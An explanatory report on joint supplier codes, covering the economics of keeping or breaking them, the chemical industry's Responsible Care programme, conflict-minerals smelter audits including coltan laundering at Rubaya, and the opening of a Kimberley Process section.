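# Joint supplier codes for screening buyers: conflict minerals, diamonds, project finance and AI chips

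## Why screening buyers alone is costly, and when a joint code can hold

A joint supplier code is a common standard that competing firms use to vet their buyers or their sources. Such codes exist for minerals that help pay for wars, for rough diamonds, for bank loans to large construction projects and for made-to-order DNA. Governments back some of these codes, while others require little more than a signature. The same idea could apply to the chips used to train and run AI systems, which only a handful of companies supply. The alternative is unilateral screening, where one supplier vets its buyers and refuses some while its rivals do not.

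Some codes have firms vet their customers, as banks and DNA makers do, while others have firms vet their sources, as phone makers and jewellers do with the smelters, mines and traders behind their materials. A firm that rejects a source has to find another, perhaps at a higher price, whereas a firm that rejects a customer loses income. Lessons from vetting sources therefore apply only partly to vetting customers.

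### What a supplier looks for, and what looking costs

A supplier vetting a buyer checks whether the buyer is who it claims to be, who owns it, what it wants the product for, and whether it will pass the product on. These are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking. They are a form of due diligence, which means the checks a firm makes on a customer or source before and during a deal. End use is what the buyer, or a later holder, actually does with the product.

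Suppliers can find a buyer's directors in a company register, but end use is harder to check because no register lists what somebody will do with a machine two years after delivery. Suppliers therefore rely on indirect signs, such as a trading company with no website ordering specialist laboratory equipment, or a delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder. As a result, they refuse some harmless buyers and approve some dangerous ones.

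Screening a buyer costs money because staff have to collect documents, search ownership records, call the buyer, and repeat the checks when ownership changes. Much of this work is the same for a small order as for a large one, and three suppliers dealing with the same buyer may each do it separately.

Refused sales can easily cost a supplier more than the checks. The supplier loses its margin, and unless its product is unique, the buyer gets the goods from a rival anyway, so the refusal doesn't improve safety. Writing about pollution, the management scholar Michael Lenox argues more generally in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003) that a firm that takes on costs its rivals avoid, with no financial gain to offset them, will eventually lose to those rivals on price.

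Paperwork also drives away buyers who would have passed the screening. A university laboratory with a deadline may choose a supplier whose order form takes five minutes over one that requires a letter from the dean. Suppliers can easily overlook this loss because buyers who abandon a questionnaire rarely tell them why.

Screening can also increase a seller's liability, because in many areas of law a seller who knew about a harmful end use, or had good reason to suspect it, faces heavier consequences than one who had no idea. A prosecutor may later use the screening records to show that an employee noticed something odd about a buyer and the firm shipped anyway, whereas a company that never asked has no such records. Legislators can change this by making checks compulsory, but where the law requires little, a firm is often better off not asking.

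### What a joint code can and cannot change

When firms share vetting, several can rely on one check of a buyer or source and split its cost. The saving is largest at a pinch point, the stage of a supply chain with the fewest firms, because one audit there covers the most trade. Honest buyers fill in one set of forms, and no member loses them to another with a shorter questionnaire. Members also all turn away a refused buyer, who could otherwise get the product from another member.

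A code may even reduce its members' liability. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry, points out that after an accident a member can argue that it followed commonly accepted practice and so was not negligent. The paper describes this as a form of insurance. The drawback is that insurance appeals most to the firms most likely to need it.

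If a joint code works, every member permanently loses the income from the buyers it refuses. The code cannot control what happens to a product once an honest-looking buyer resells it, and it does not bind suppliers that never joined, which can serve the buyers that members turn away. Because membership is voluntary, a member facing punishment can simply leave, as Lenox notes, and competition law limits what the remaining members may do about it. Softer pressure is possible where rivals work together. Bos, Contreras and Kleimeier argue in *Self-Regulation in Collaborative Environments* that a bank that vets its projects does more than its share of the work in a joint loan with a bank that does not, and therefore presses the other bank to join the code.

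### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its numbers serve only to show how the parts fit together.

Three equal suppliers sell the same product. Each earns 100 a year before losses from a scandal or a harsh rule that follows one. Either would hit all three suppliers, no matter whose customer caused it. These losses average 12 a year for each supplier (for example, a one-in-ten chance each year of losing 120). Each supplier earns 6 of its 100 from buyers who would fail vetting. Vetting every buyer costs 3 in total, whether one supplier pays or all three share the cost.

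| Situation | Yearly earnings of one supplier |
|---|---|
| Nobody screens | 100 − 12 = 88 |
| This supplier screens alone | 88 − 6 − 3 = 79 |
| All three keep a code | 100 − 6 − 1 = 93 |
| This supplier secretly breaks the code | 93 + 1 + 18 = 112 |

A supplier that screens alone loses 6 in sales, pays the whole 3 for vetting, and still bears the full expected loss of 12, because the buyers it refuses go to its rivals. Those rivals gain from its screening and earn 91 each. Under a code that every supplier keeps, each loses the 6 in sales and pays 1 for vetting, but the expected loss of 12 is gone. Every supplier would prefer the 93 it earns under the code to the 88 it earns when nobody screens, but none wants to screen first and earn 79.

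Firms that reach 93 each under a joint code may not stay there, because a member can defect, meaning it breaks the code, openly or secretly, to win sales. In this example, a secret defector saves its vetting costs of 1 and gains the unsafe buyers of all three firms, worth 18. It earns 112 until the others find out, when they abandon the code and every firm goes back to 88 permanently.

Whether cheating pays depends on how long it stays hidden and how much the firm cares about later years. Let k be the number of years until detection, and let d be the yearly discount factor, so that at d = 0.9 an income of 100 next year counts as 90 today. Over an unlimited future:

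- keeping the code is worth 93 / (1 − d)
- breaking it is worth [112 × (1 − d^k) + 88 × d^k] / (1 − d)

Keeping the code is at least as good when 93 ≥ 112 − 24 × d^k, which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (112 − 93) / (112 − 88) = 19/24 ≈ 0.79

The numerator is what a defector gains in each year of cheating, and the denominator is how far its income falls when the code collapses. At d = 0.9, the code holds if audits take two years to detect cheating, since 0.9² = 0.81, but fails if they take three, since 0.9³ = 0.73.

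The example assumes that the expected loss of 12 returns only when the code collapses, which favors cheats because unsafe buyers are getting the product all along. If the loss returned at once, the defector would earn 100 instead of 112, the threshold would fall to 7/12, or 0.58, and at d = 0.9 the code could survive a lag of five years. The loss probably returns sometime between these two points, because scandals take time to surface.

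A joint code is harder to sustain with more suppliers. With ten equal firms instead of three, and the same total vetting bill, a lone defector gains the unsafe buyers of all ten, worth 60. The threshold rises to about 0.91, so at d = 0.9 the code fails even if the others catch the defector within a year. This assumes that one firm can serve all those buyers, which may not be true, but a buyer's business is still worth more to a defector when more firms refuse that buyer.

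A supplier outside the code can undermine it without breaking any promise. Suppose a fourth supplier doesn't join and sells to enough of the refused buyers to restore half the expected loss. Each member, having paid for vetting and turned away customers, then earns 93 − 6 = 87, slightly less than the 88 it would earn with no code. With these numbers, members do at least as well with the code as without it only if the outsider restores no more than five-twelfths of the expected loss.

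In a shortage, suppliers can sell every unit they make, so refusing a sale costs nothing because the goods go to the next buyer in the queue. A supplier that screens alone then loses only the 3 it spends on vetting. A code kept by all yields 100 − 1 = 99, and a defector gains only the 1 it saves on checks, because it could have sold the same units to safe buyers. The threshold drops to (100 − 99) / (100 − 88) = 1/12, or about 0.08. At d = 0.9, such a code could survive more than twenty years of undetected cheating.

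Suppliers will still be tempted to sell to unsafe buyers during a shortage if those buyers will pay more than anyone else in the queue, because refusing them costs the difference in price. Once supply catches up, the threshold also returns to 0.79, and a code that looked stable during the shortage may then fail even if its rules and members stay the same.

The example leaves out the honest buyers who give up on the paperwork, and the liability that comes with knowing more about buyers. Both would bring the lone screener's figure below 79. A code removes most of the loss of honest buyers, at least among its members, and perhaps some of the liability.

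### A cartel pays its members, a safety code does not

Economists use the same kind of formula for cartels, groups of sellers who agree to keep prices up. Cartel members are also tempted to cheat, and they also worry about how quickly others will notice. But a cartel by itself raises its members' profits, while a safety code by itself lowers them. Without the shared danger, each supplier in the example would earn 100 with no code and 93 with one.

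The code therefore depends on a benefit from outside, such as access to a market that excludes non-members, a better reputation, or avoided regulation. In the example, this benefit is the avoided loss of 12. Even if nobody ever cheats, the code is worth having only if the benefit exceeds 7. Raising the benefit to 20 lowers the threshold from 0.79 to 0.59, which allows a detection lag of four years at d = 0.9.

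Defection is probably also harder to detect in a safety code than in a cartel. When a cartel member cuts its price, the others lose customers and start asking why. A defector from a safety code takes business that the others had already turned away, so their own sales don't drop when it defects.

Theorists have studied avoided regulation more than any other outside benefit. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), consumers need to put in effort to organise and press for a law, and firms can restrain themselves just enough that the effort is no longer worthwhile. Firms therefore have a reason to act before legislators do, but only to the extent that the threat of a law is credible.

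Reputation works in a similar way when the public cannot tell one firm from another. For example, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites earlier research finding that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company that issued the recall. Barnett and King call this shared exposure a commons, by analogy with a pasture that every herder uses and anyone can ruin.

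Their own evidence comes from the US chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's reputation was already poor, and it kept getting worse. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to figures that King and Lenox cite. In October 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (since renamed the American Chemistry Council), launched a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

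Barnett and King measured how the share prices of other chemical firms moved in the five days after an accident at one of them. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost firms with operations in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, the industry's joint code, it cost them about 1.1%, and afterwards the effect was negligible. Other things changed over those years too, and the models explain only 1 or 2% of the variation in share prices, so it is uncertain how much the code contributed. Still, the timing is consistent with the code having helped, and the losses shrank specifically when the firm that had the accident was a member.

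The same study found that members gained no more protection than non-members, so a chemical firm could stay out of the code, pay nothing, and still benefit from the calmer market it created. Lenox suggests that such codes survive because the largest firms, such as Dow and DuPont in chemicals, have so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they keep paying even when others free-ride.

### Responsible Care, a code that expelled nobody

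Responsible Care mainly governed how firms ran their own plants, although parts of it also called on members to audit suppliers and customers, so it is only partly comparable to a code for screening buyers. It is still useful because US chemical plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers can compare what members did with what they had promised, which very few industry codes allow.

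The code had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices. It called for firms to work on reducing pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. No outside verification was required. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so at the time King and Lenox wrote.

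Economists expect that firms with something to hide may join a programme like this to improve their reputation (adverse selection), and that members may reduce their efforts once they have joined (moral hazard). To test for both, King and Lenox assembled emissions records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were by 1996. Because members were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

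To compare plants fairly, King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and narrow line of business, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below that prediction. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

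Members were dirtier than non-members, both relative to their own line of business and because they worked in dirtier lines of business. They were also larger, better known and more focused on chemicals. Part of this could reflect who already belonged to the trade association when it adopted the code, rather than dirty firms rushing to join. But King and Lenox looked separately at firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 and found that they too were dirtier than the firms that stayed out, though by a smaller margin. Firms that left the code were also dirtier than those that stayed out. King and Lenox add that members may just have reported their emissions more carefully.

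The evidence on moral hazard is weaker. In the simpler statistical model, members improved slightly but significantly more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant in a stricter model that compares each firm with itself over time, but that estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. A before-and-after comparison agrees with the simpler model. Non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990 than before it, while members continued at about their old pace. Total toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so members were still improving. King and Lenox reasonably conclude that they can be more confident that the code did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

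The best evidence on whether expulsion would have helped comes from a later comparison by Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003), which covered four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary, dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply, and the less successful ones had none. This fits the theory well, but the sample contains only four programmes, which also differed in other ways, and Lenox presents the role of expulsion as a conjecture.

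Expulsion is also a limited punishment, as the worked example shows, because an expelled supplier is free to sell to everyone the members refuse. It hurts the supplier only if customers or a regulator valued its membership.

Later studies used better methods and found more mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the early work was weakened by self-selection. The firms that join a code may be the ones that find pollution hardest to cut, so comparing members with non-members can wrongly attribute to the code a problem that members already had. To address this, they looked for factors that affect a firm's decision to join but don't directly affect emissions at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it would not directly change emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana.

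The published version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this approach to data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year at the time, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

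The same two economists then found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) reports that membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. A different method, which pairs members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. The larger figure deserves some suspicion, but both estimates show fewer accidents.

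The results may differ because an accident makes the news and lowers share prices across the whole industry, while emissions somewhat above the norm for a plant's line of business do neither. If members focused on avoiding that shared penalty, that would explain roughly this pattern. It suggests that a code changes behaviour mostly on matters that outsiders are watching, though none of these studies tests that directly.

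In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the early findings by saying it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 the association required every member to obtain outside certification. Nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

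Audits alone seem to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of the certification rule on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. In the formula, an audit shortens k, the time until others notice, but being noticed deters nobody unless it leads to a penalty.

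The joint code of US nuclear operators was backed by a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close plants. The operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and King and Lenox cite it as a code that appears to have worked. It also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation had already reduced competition between them. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

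## Conflict minerals: one audit of each smelter, used by thousands of companies

Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo have long made money from the mining of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, for example by charging miners for access to a mine. All four metals are used in electronics, so campaigners pressed phone and computer makers to find out where their metal came from. The companies worked through their trade body, now called the Responsible Business Alliance, to build a shared audit of the smelters that supply them all, rather than each trying to trace its own supply.

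Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law mostly about banks, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies disclose their use of these metals from Congo and its neighbours. The SEC adopted its rule in 2012, and the first reports came in 2014. According to *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress hoped to cut the armed groups' income and so push them to stop fighting. But the law requires only disclosure. A company that finds its purchases supported the conflict faces no sanction, as Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*.

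Here companies vet their sources, not their customers.

### Why the audit happens at the smelter

A phone maker buys capacitors from a component maker, which buys tantalum powder from a smelter, which buys ore from a trader, who may have bought it from several mines. The ore travels to the smelter in bags, which can carry tags and papers. Smelting then mixes ore from different mines, so nobody can trace a finished capacitor back to a particular mine.

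Smelters are also the pinch point of the supply chain, because there are far fewer of them than mines or electronics firms. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), the part of the alliance that runs the audits, makes this argument in its *SEMI Webinar on Critical Minerals, Due Diligence, and the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025). It adds that car makers and chip makers share the same smelters, so one audit can serve several industries. If a thousand companies each checked the same 200 smelters, they would carry out 200,000 checks, while a shared system needs 200.

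### What the auditor checks

The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) calls its programme the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP). Its *RMAP Tin and Tantalum Standard* (2017) sets the rules for two of the four metals. Smelters join voluntarily and agree to pay for the audit, open their finance, purchasing and transport departments to an approved outside auditor, and publish a sourcing policy and a summary of the result. A first audit covers the previous year.

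The auditor checks whether the smelter knows its suppliers. The smelter should have identified each supplier and its owners, and compared their names with government sanctions lists. It must also record every delivery and establish where newly mined ore came from. Scrap needs no proof of origin if the smelter can show that it is scrap, and neither does material held in stock for more than three years.

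The auditor then checks that the quantities add up. Opening stock plus deliveries, minus shipments and estimated losses, must match what is in the warehouse to within 10% of the material processed. A smelter that processes 200 tonnes a year is therefore allowed a gap of nearly 20 tonnes, although it is supposed to investigate any discrepancy.

How much further the checks go depends on where the ore comes from. Every smelter must treat Congo and nine nearby countries, including Rwanda, as high-risk. Other red flags include ore from a country that exports more of a mineral than its mines could plausibly produce. For high-risk ore, the smelter has to document the route from the mine, find out who controls the mine and the roads, and arrange assessments on the ground. It can rely partly on a local scheme that monitors mines and tags bags of ore, such as ITSCI, which the tin and tantalum industries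 set up in 2010.

If the smelter passes, RMI lists it as "conformant". Smelters that process high-risk ore need a new audit every year, while those RMI accepts into a lower-risk programme need one every three years. A smelter that fails because of unresolved problems must wait six months before trying again. Its next audit also covers the time since the last one, up to two years.

Conformant status means that the smelter has and follows procedures in line with guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The standard explicitly does not certify that the metal is conflict-free, although buyers often treat conformant status as proof that it is.

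### How one result reaches thousands of companies

RMI publishes the list of conformant smelters and gives its members, more than 500 companies, extra data on the countries the smelters' ore comes from. Most companies don't buy from smelters directly, so they need to know which smelters processed the metal in the parts they buy. RMI provides a standard spreadsheet for this, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. A component maker lists its smelters on the form and sends it to its customer, who combines it with forms from other suppliers and passes the result on. The company at the end of the chain compares the names with RMI's list.

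Colgate-Palmolive (2026) got completed forms from every supplier it surveyed. Of the smelters they named, 67% were conformant or had a comparable status in May 2026. A company can use the template to learn which smelters to ask about, but the template relies on suppliers' own reports. The company also can't simply drop a smelter that is four steps away in its supply chain and also supplies its competitors.

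RMI can also accept another programme's audit as equivalent to its own, so a smelter doesn't need two similar audits for two groups of customers. Conformant smelters benefit when they sell metal to other smelters too, because the buyers don't have to trace its origin again.

The smelter pays for the audit and can spread the cost over all its customers, including those that never asked for one. This solves part of the lone screener's problem, but it also gives auditors some reason to be lenient, because their fees come from the companies they judge. Losing conformant status is probably a stronger threat than expulsion from the chemical industry's Responsible Care code would have been, because customers' contracts often require conformant smelters.

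The number of conformant smelters rose from 2 in 2010 to 313 in July 2025, by RMI's count. That total covers more minerals than it used to, however:

| Conformant smelters and refiners | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tantalum | 2 | 43 | 40 | 34 | 35 |
| Tin | 0 | 22 | 74 | 54 | 53 |
| Tungsten | 0 | 9 | 42 | 38 | 35 |
| Gold | 0 | 56 | 103 | 98 | 91 |
| Those four metals | 2 | 130 | 259 | 224 | 214 |
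| Cobalt, nickel, copper and others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 99 |
| Total | 2 | 130 | 259 | 260 | 313 |

For the four original metals, the count peaked in 2018 and has since fallen by about a sixth. The sharpest drop was in tin, from 74 smelters in 2018 to 45 in 2019. Some may have left because the stricter 2017 standard had just taken effect, though mergers and closures would also lower the count. Most of the growth came between 2012, when the SEC adopted its rule, and 2015, the year after the first filings, which suggests that the law was a major reason smelters joined.

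### Rival standards for tin, and recognition by the EU

Shared vetting saves money only while buyers accept the same audit. RMI and the International Tin Association, the producers' trade body, jointly wrote criteria for tin smelters, and both assessed smelters against them from 2023 to 2025. RMI stopped on 1 January 2026, saying that few smelters had used its assessments, and went back to its own standard. The association kept the criteria under its own code, where it reports strong uptake, and says keeping them preserves "audit choice".

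Having a choice between the two organisations helps smelters if each accepts the other's results. Both say they want to avoid duplicate assessments, but if they don't accept each other's results, a smelter may have to pay for two. Smelters might also pick whichever auditor asks fewer questions, although there is no evidence yet that this has happened in tin.

Government recognition can make one standard more valuable than its rivals. Under the EU's Conflict Minerals Regulation of 2017, companies that import more than certain yearly amounts of the four metals and their ores must manage supply-chain risks, undergo independent audits and publish what they do. Unlike the American rule, the regulation covers conflict areas worldwide, according to Linklaters' *EU formally recognises first supply chain due diligence scheme*.

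In June 2019 RMI asked the EU to recognise its audits. The European Commission told RMI in January 2022 that the scheme didn't meet all the criteria. RMI applied again that May, and the Commission granted recognition in October 2025 with *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2071* (2025).

The European Commission's recognition of RMAP helps smelters and refiners that import ore into the EU, because they are the ones audited. A company that imports finished metal still has to meet its own obligations, though it can use a smelter's audit report as evidence. According to the Responsible Minerals Initiative's (RMI's) *RMI RMAP is First Scheme Recognized by European Commission* (2025), recognition doesn't extend to other schemes whose audits RMI accepts. The Commission plans to publish its own list of responsible smelters, which would probably make conformant status more valuable.

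### What companies spent and what they found out

The SEC estimated in 2012 that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion at first on complying with the rule, and $207 million to $609 million a year after that. The National Association of Manufacturers, an industry lobby, expected $9 billion to $16 billion. The leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cite a much lower estimate from 2015, $709 million and six million staff hours, in a letter asking the president to end or loosen the rule. If that estimate covers the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, the average company spent about $540,000 and used more than two employees' full working time for a year.

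Shared audits spare companies from inspecting smelters, but each company still has to work out which smelters it depends on. To do that, a large manufacturer may have to collect forms from thousands of suppliers.

Many companies still couldn't say where their metal came from. Among those that went beyond an initial inquiry to full due diligence, GAO estimated that 44% could not determine the origin in 2020. The figure was 53% in 2022, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals*, and 62% in 2023. These estimates come from samples of filings (100 of 1,017 in 2023), so some of the rise may be noise, but they show no sign that companies improved with practice.

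But experts and industry representatives told GAO that the rule had led companies to track minerals more carefully and had made people more aware of the link between minerals and armed groups.

### When avoiding a region is cheaper than checking it

A company can also avoid the problem by buying nothing from central Africa. Under RMI's standard, a smelter with only low-risk sources doesn't have to trace ore from the mine or manage risks there, and it may need an audit only every three years instead of every year. The extra checks on Congolese ore would be worthwhile only if Australian or Brazilian ore were considerably more expensive.

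In 2015 a Rwandan minister told Congress that the result was an "Africa-free" minerals market instead of a conflict-free one. The House committee leaders quote him in their letter, along with press reports that the law had pushed millions of miners and their families deeper into poverty. They want the rule removed, so they had a strong reason to choose the most damaging evidence. But other evidence supports the basic point. Under the OECD guidance behind the audits, companies should stay and reduce risks where they can, because campaigners and governments feared a boycott.

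In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), the economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim compared violence in parts of eastern Congo that had tin, tantalum and tungsten mines with violence in parts that didn't, before and after the law. They found that looting of civilians increased and that battles between militias moved towards gold-mining areas. They argue that a militia that taxes a mine every month has a reason to keep the miners safe and working. If the mine loses its buyers, the militia may rob people instead or fight over gold, which is easier to smuggle.

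Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt used a longer run of data in *More legislation, more violence?* (2018). They estimated that the law raised the incidence of battles by 44% and of looting by 51% in areas with an average number of gold mines, compared with the years before it.

In *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) found that conflict in mining regions fell, especially where tin, tantalum and tungsten were abundant relative to gold. This may not contradict the earlier studies, which mainly capture the shock of 2010 and 2011, when buyers left, while the 2024 paper covers what happened once companies had to file reports. Both sets of results are consistent with armed groups losing interest in the audited metals and turning to gold. If so, the audit would have worked for the metals it covers but done little to help people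 living near gold mines.

GAO's own analysis, covering July 2004 to December 2022, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It found that the rule was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines. GAO also compared each neighbouring country with a weighted mix of similar countries and found no effect. The SEC disputed some of the findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that didn't materially change its results.

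Congo's government banned small-scale mining in its eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, right after Congress passed the law, so it is hard to tell from any of these studies how much of the early damage the law caused. The shift towards gold seems fairly solid because several studies found it using different methods, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

Companies that screen customers are less likely to abandon a whole region, because they would lose the sales there. They might still do so where sales are small and checks are expensive, for example in a poor country with only a few honest buyers.

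### Rubaya: good paperwork for smuggled ore

The most serious test of the system so far is at Rubaya, a group of mines in eastern Congo that produces around 15% of the world's tantalum, from an ore called coltan. M23, an armed group backed by Rwanda, captured the mines in April 2024. It charges traders $4 a kilo, which United Nations experts estimate earns it about $800,000 a month. They also estimate that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month to Rwanda between May and October 2024.

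In *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), a year-long investigation by the London campaign group Global Witness, four traders said they sold smuggled Rubaya coltan to exporters in the ITSCI scheme, whose tags then made it look Rwandan. Global Witness concluded that at least five of the seven companies that exported about 85% of Rwanda's coltan bought conflict coltan. The ore then went through middlemen to smelters, mostly in China, and may have ended up in products from Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and others.

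Global Witness identified eight smelters that handled most of Rwanda's coltan. It found that at least four had probably processed ore linked to the war, but all eight passed RMI's assessment in 2024 or 2025.

An auditor can do the job properly and still miss minerals with false origin papers, because each audit covers only one smelter. Suppose a mine can produce 10 tonnes a year, and three smelters each buy 8 tonnes that year with papers from that mine. Each purchase looks plausible to an auditor who sees only that smelter's books, but together they come to 24 tonnes, so at least 14 must have come from somewhere else. RMI acknowledges in its standard that other buyers may be taking unknown quantities from the same mine.

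Pooling purchase records across smelters would expose the gap, but it would also mean collecting sensitive data about competitors, which would need care under competition law. Germany paid for a chemical test that can identify where coltan was mined, but Rwanda has refused to use it, questioning its reliability.

The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) rejected the findings. Its *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026) argues that shipping data can't show where or when ore was mined, since a load may sit in a warehouse for months, and that RMI's auditors review hundreds or thousands of transactions per smelter. That is a fair objection to claims about particular shipments, but it doesn't help much with laundered ore, because the paperwork for those transactions will also look fine. RMI says it is considering how to use broader trade data.

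ITSCI (2026) objects that Global Witness identified no specific shipment that financed the conflict, and that Rwanda has real coltan mines. It says it hands out tags every two weeks based on what each mine can plausibly produce. It also disputes that it dominates the market, since in 2025 it traced 2,038 tonnes of Rwandan coltan exports while other countries recorded imports of 3,264 tonnes from Rwanda. ITSCI therefore did not trace more than a third of the recorded imports, and no single scheme covers the whole trade.

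Rival schemes also weaken ITSCI's punishments. ITSCI suspended the exporter Philbert Trading Minerals in November 2025, and Philbert began working with a rival scheme, Better Mining, the same month. Another exporter, Sunrise Metal Company, stopped exporting after ITSCI suspended it in April 2025. A new company at the same address began selling to three of Sunrise's former customers at exactly the same time, and it also works with Better Mining. Neither Sunrise nor the new company replied to Global Witness. Better Mining denies tagging conflict coltan.

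RMI and ITSCI had already been arguing since 2022 over whether RMI should recognise ITSCI's monitoring. In July 2024 RMI paused the recognition process, saying that ITSCI had not met its terms or answered questions about the worsening conflict, as reported in Metalnomist's *ITSCI calls on RMI to clarify* (2024). ITSCI maintains that it had itself paused the process in December 2023, and that RMI is now ending this kind of recognition.

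The two sides also disagree about what buyers should do. Global Witness wants companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves Rubaya, unless they check the ore's origin directly before export. ITSCI calls this the kind of blanket withdrawal that the OECD guidance was meant to prevent. Apple has already gone further, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major electronic firms allegedly sourcing conflict coltan*. It told its suppliers that their smelters must stop buying the four metals from both Congo and Rwanda, because it feared that industry schemes could no longer do the necessary checks. When such a large buyer loses confidence in shared vetting, both smugglers and honest Rwandan miners lose a market.

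### A weaker American rule, and a Chinese ban

In August 2015 a US appeals court held that part of the SEC's rule violated companies' free speech by making them declare that their products had not been found to be conflict-free. In April 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the full due diligence and the report describing it. That position still stood in May 2026, but companies had to file the basic disclosure form by 1 June, according to Mondaq's *Conflict minerals disclosures due June 1, 2026*.

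Most companies kept filing the full report anyway, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End?* They already had the staff and forms, and their customers still asked for the information. This is some evidence that a code can outlast the legal threat that helped create it, at least for a while.

The rule may not last. A House committee voted 30–24 in January 2026 to advance a bill that would repeal it, according to APA Engineering's *U.S. Introduces Bill to Repeal Conflict Minerals Disclosure Rules*. In June the committee's leaders asked the president to end, revise or waive it. As of early December, neither a repeal nor a waiver appears to have followed.

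The more immediate threat to the audits came from China. On 5 August 2026 its Ministry of Commerce banned people and organisations in China from dealing with the Responsible Business Alliance, which it accused of supporting US sanctions over Xinjiang. The order doesn't name RMI but probably covers it, according to Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China’s Countermeasure List* (2026). Companies that violate the ban could face restrictions on imports and exports. A day later a Chinese metals trade body told its industry to stop audits, fee payments and data submissions, according to MLex's *Chinese mineral companies urged to halt Responsible Business Alliance cooperation* (2026).

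The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) postponed its assessments in China, the president of the tantalum industry's trade body told members (Fehling, in *Official Statement*). RMI also extended the validity of existing assessments until further notice, so Chinese smelters stay on its public list (Responsible Minerals Initiative, *RBA Statement on China Ministry of Commerce Decision*, 2026). Six of the eight smelters that Global Witness linked to Rwandan coltan are in China. They are still on the list, but nobody from RMI's programme is currently checking what they buy.

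## The Kimberley Process: diamond certificates enforced by governments

China could halt the smelter audits with a single order because a private association runs them. Governments themselves run the diamond trade's code, the Kimberley Process, which is named after the South African mining city where talks began in May 2000. They certify every export of rough (uncut) diamonds and refuse rough diamonds from countries outside the scheme. Like the smelter audits, the scheme vets sources, not customers. It took effect in January 2003 and now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union counted as one participant, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026).

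### Why De Beers wanted certification

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly with diamonds. UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, at times controlled as much as 70% of the country's diamond production, according to the Norwegian research institute Fafo. Global Witness reported on the trade in Angola in December 1998, and the charity Partnership Africa Canada reported on Sierra Leone in January 2000. The industry and the governments of diamond countries feared a consumer boycott, according to *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) by the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, the campaign groups that observe the scheme.

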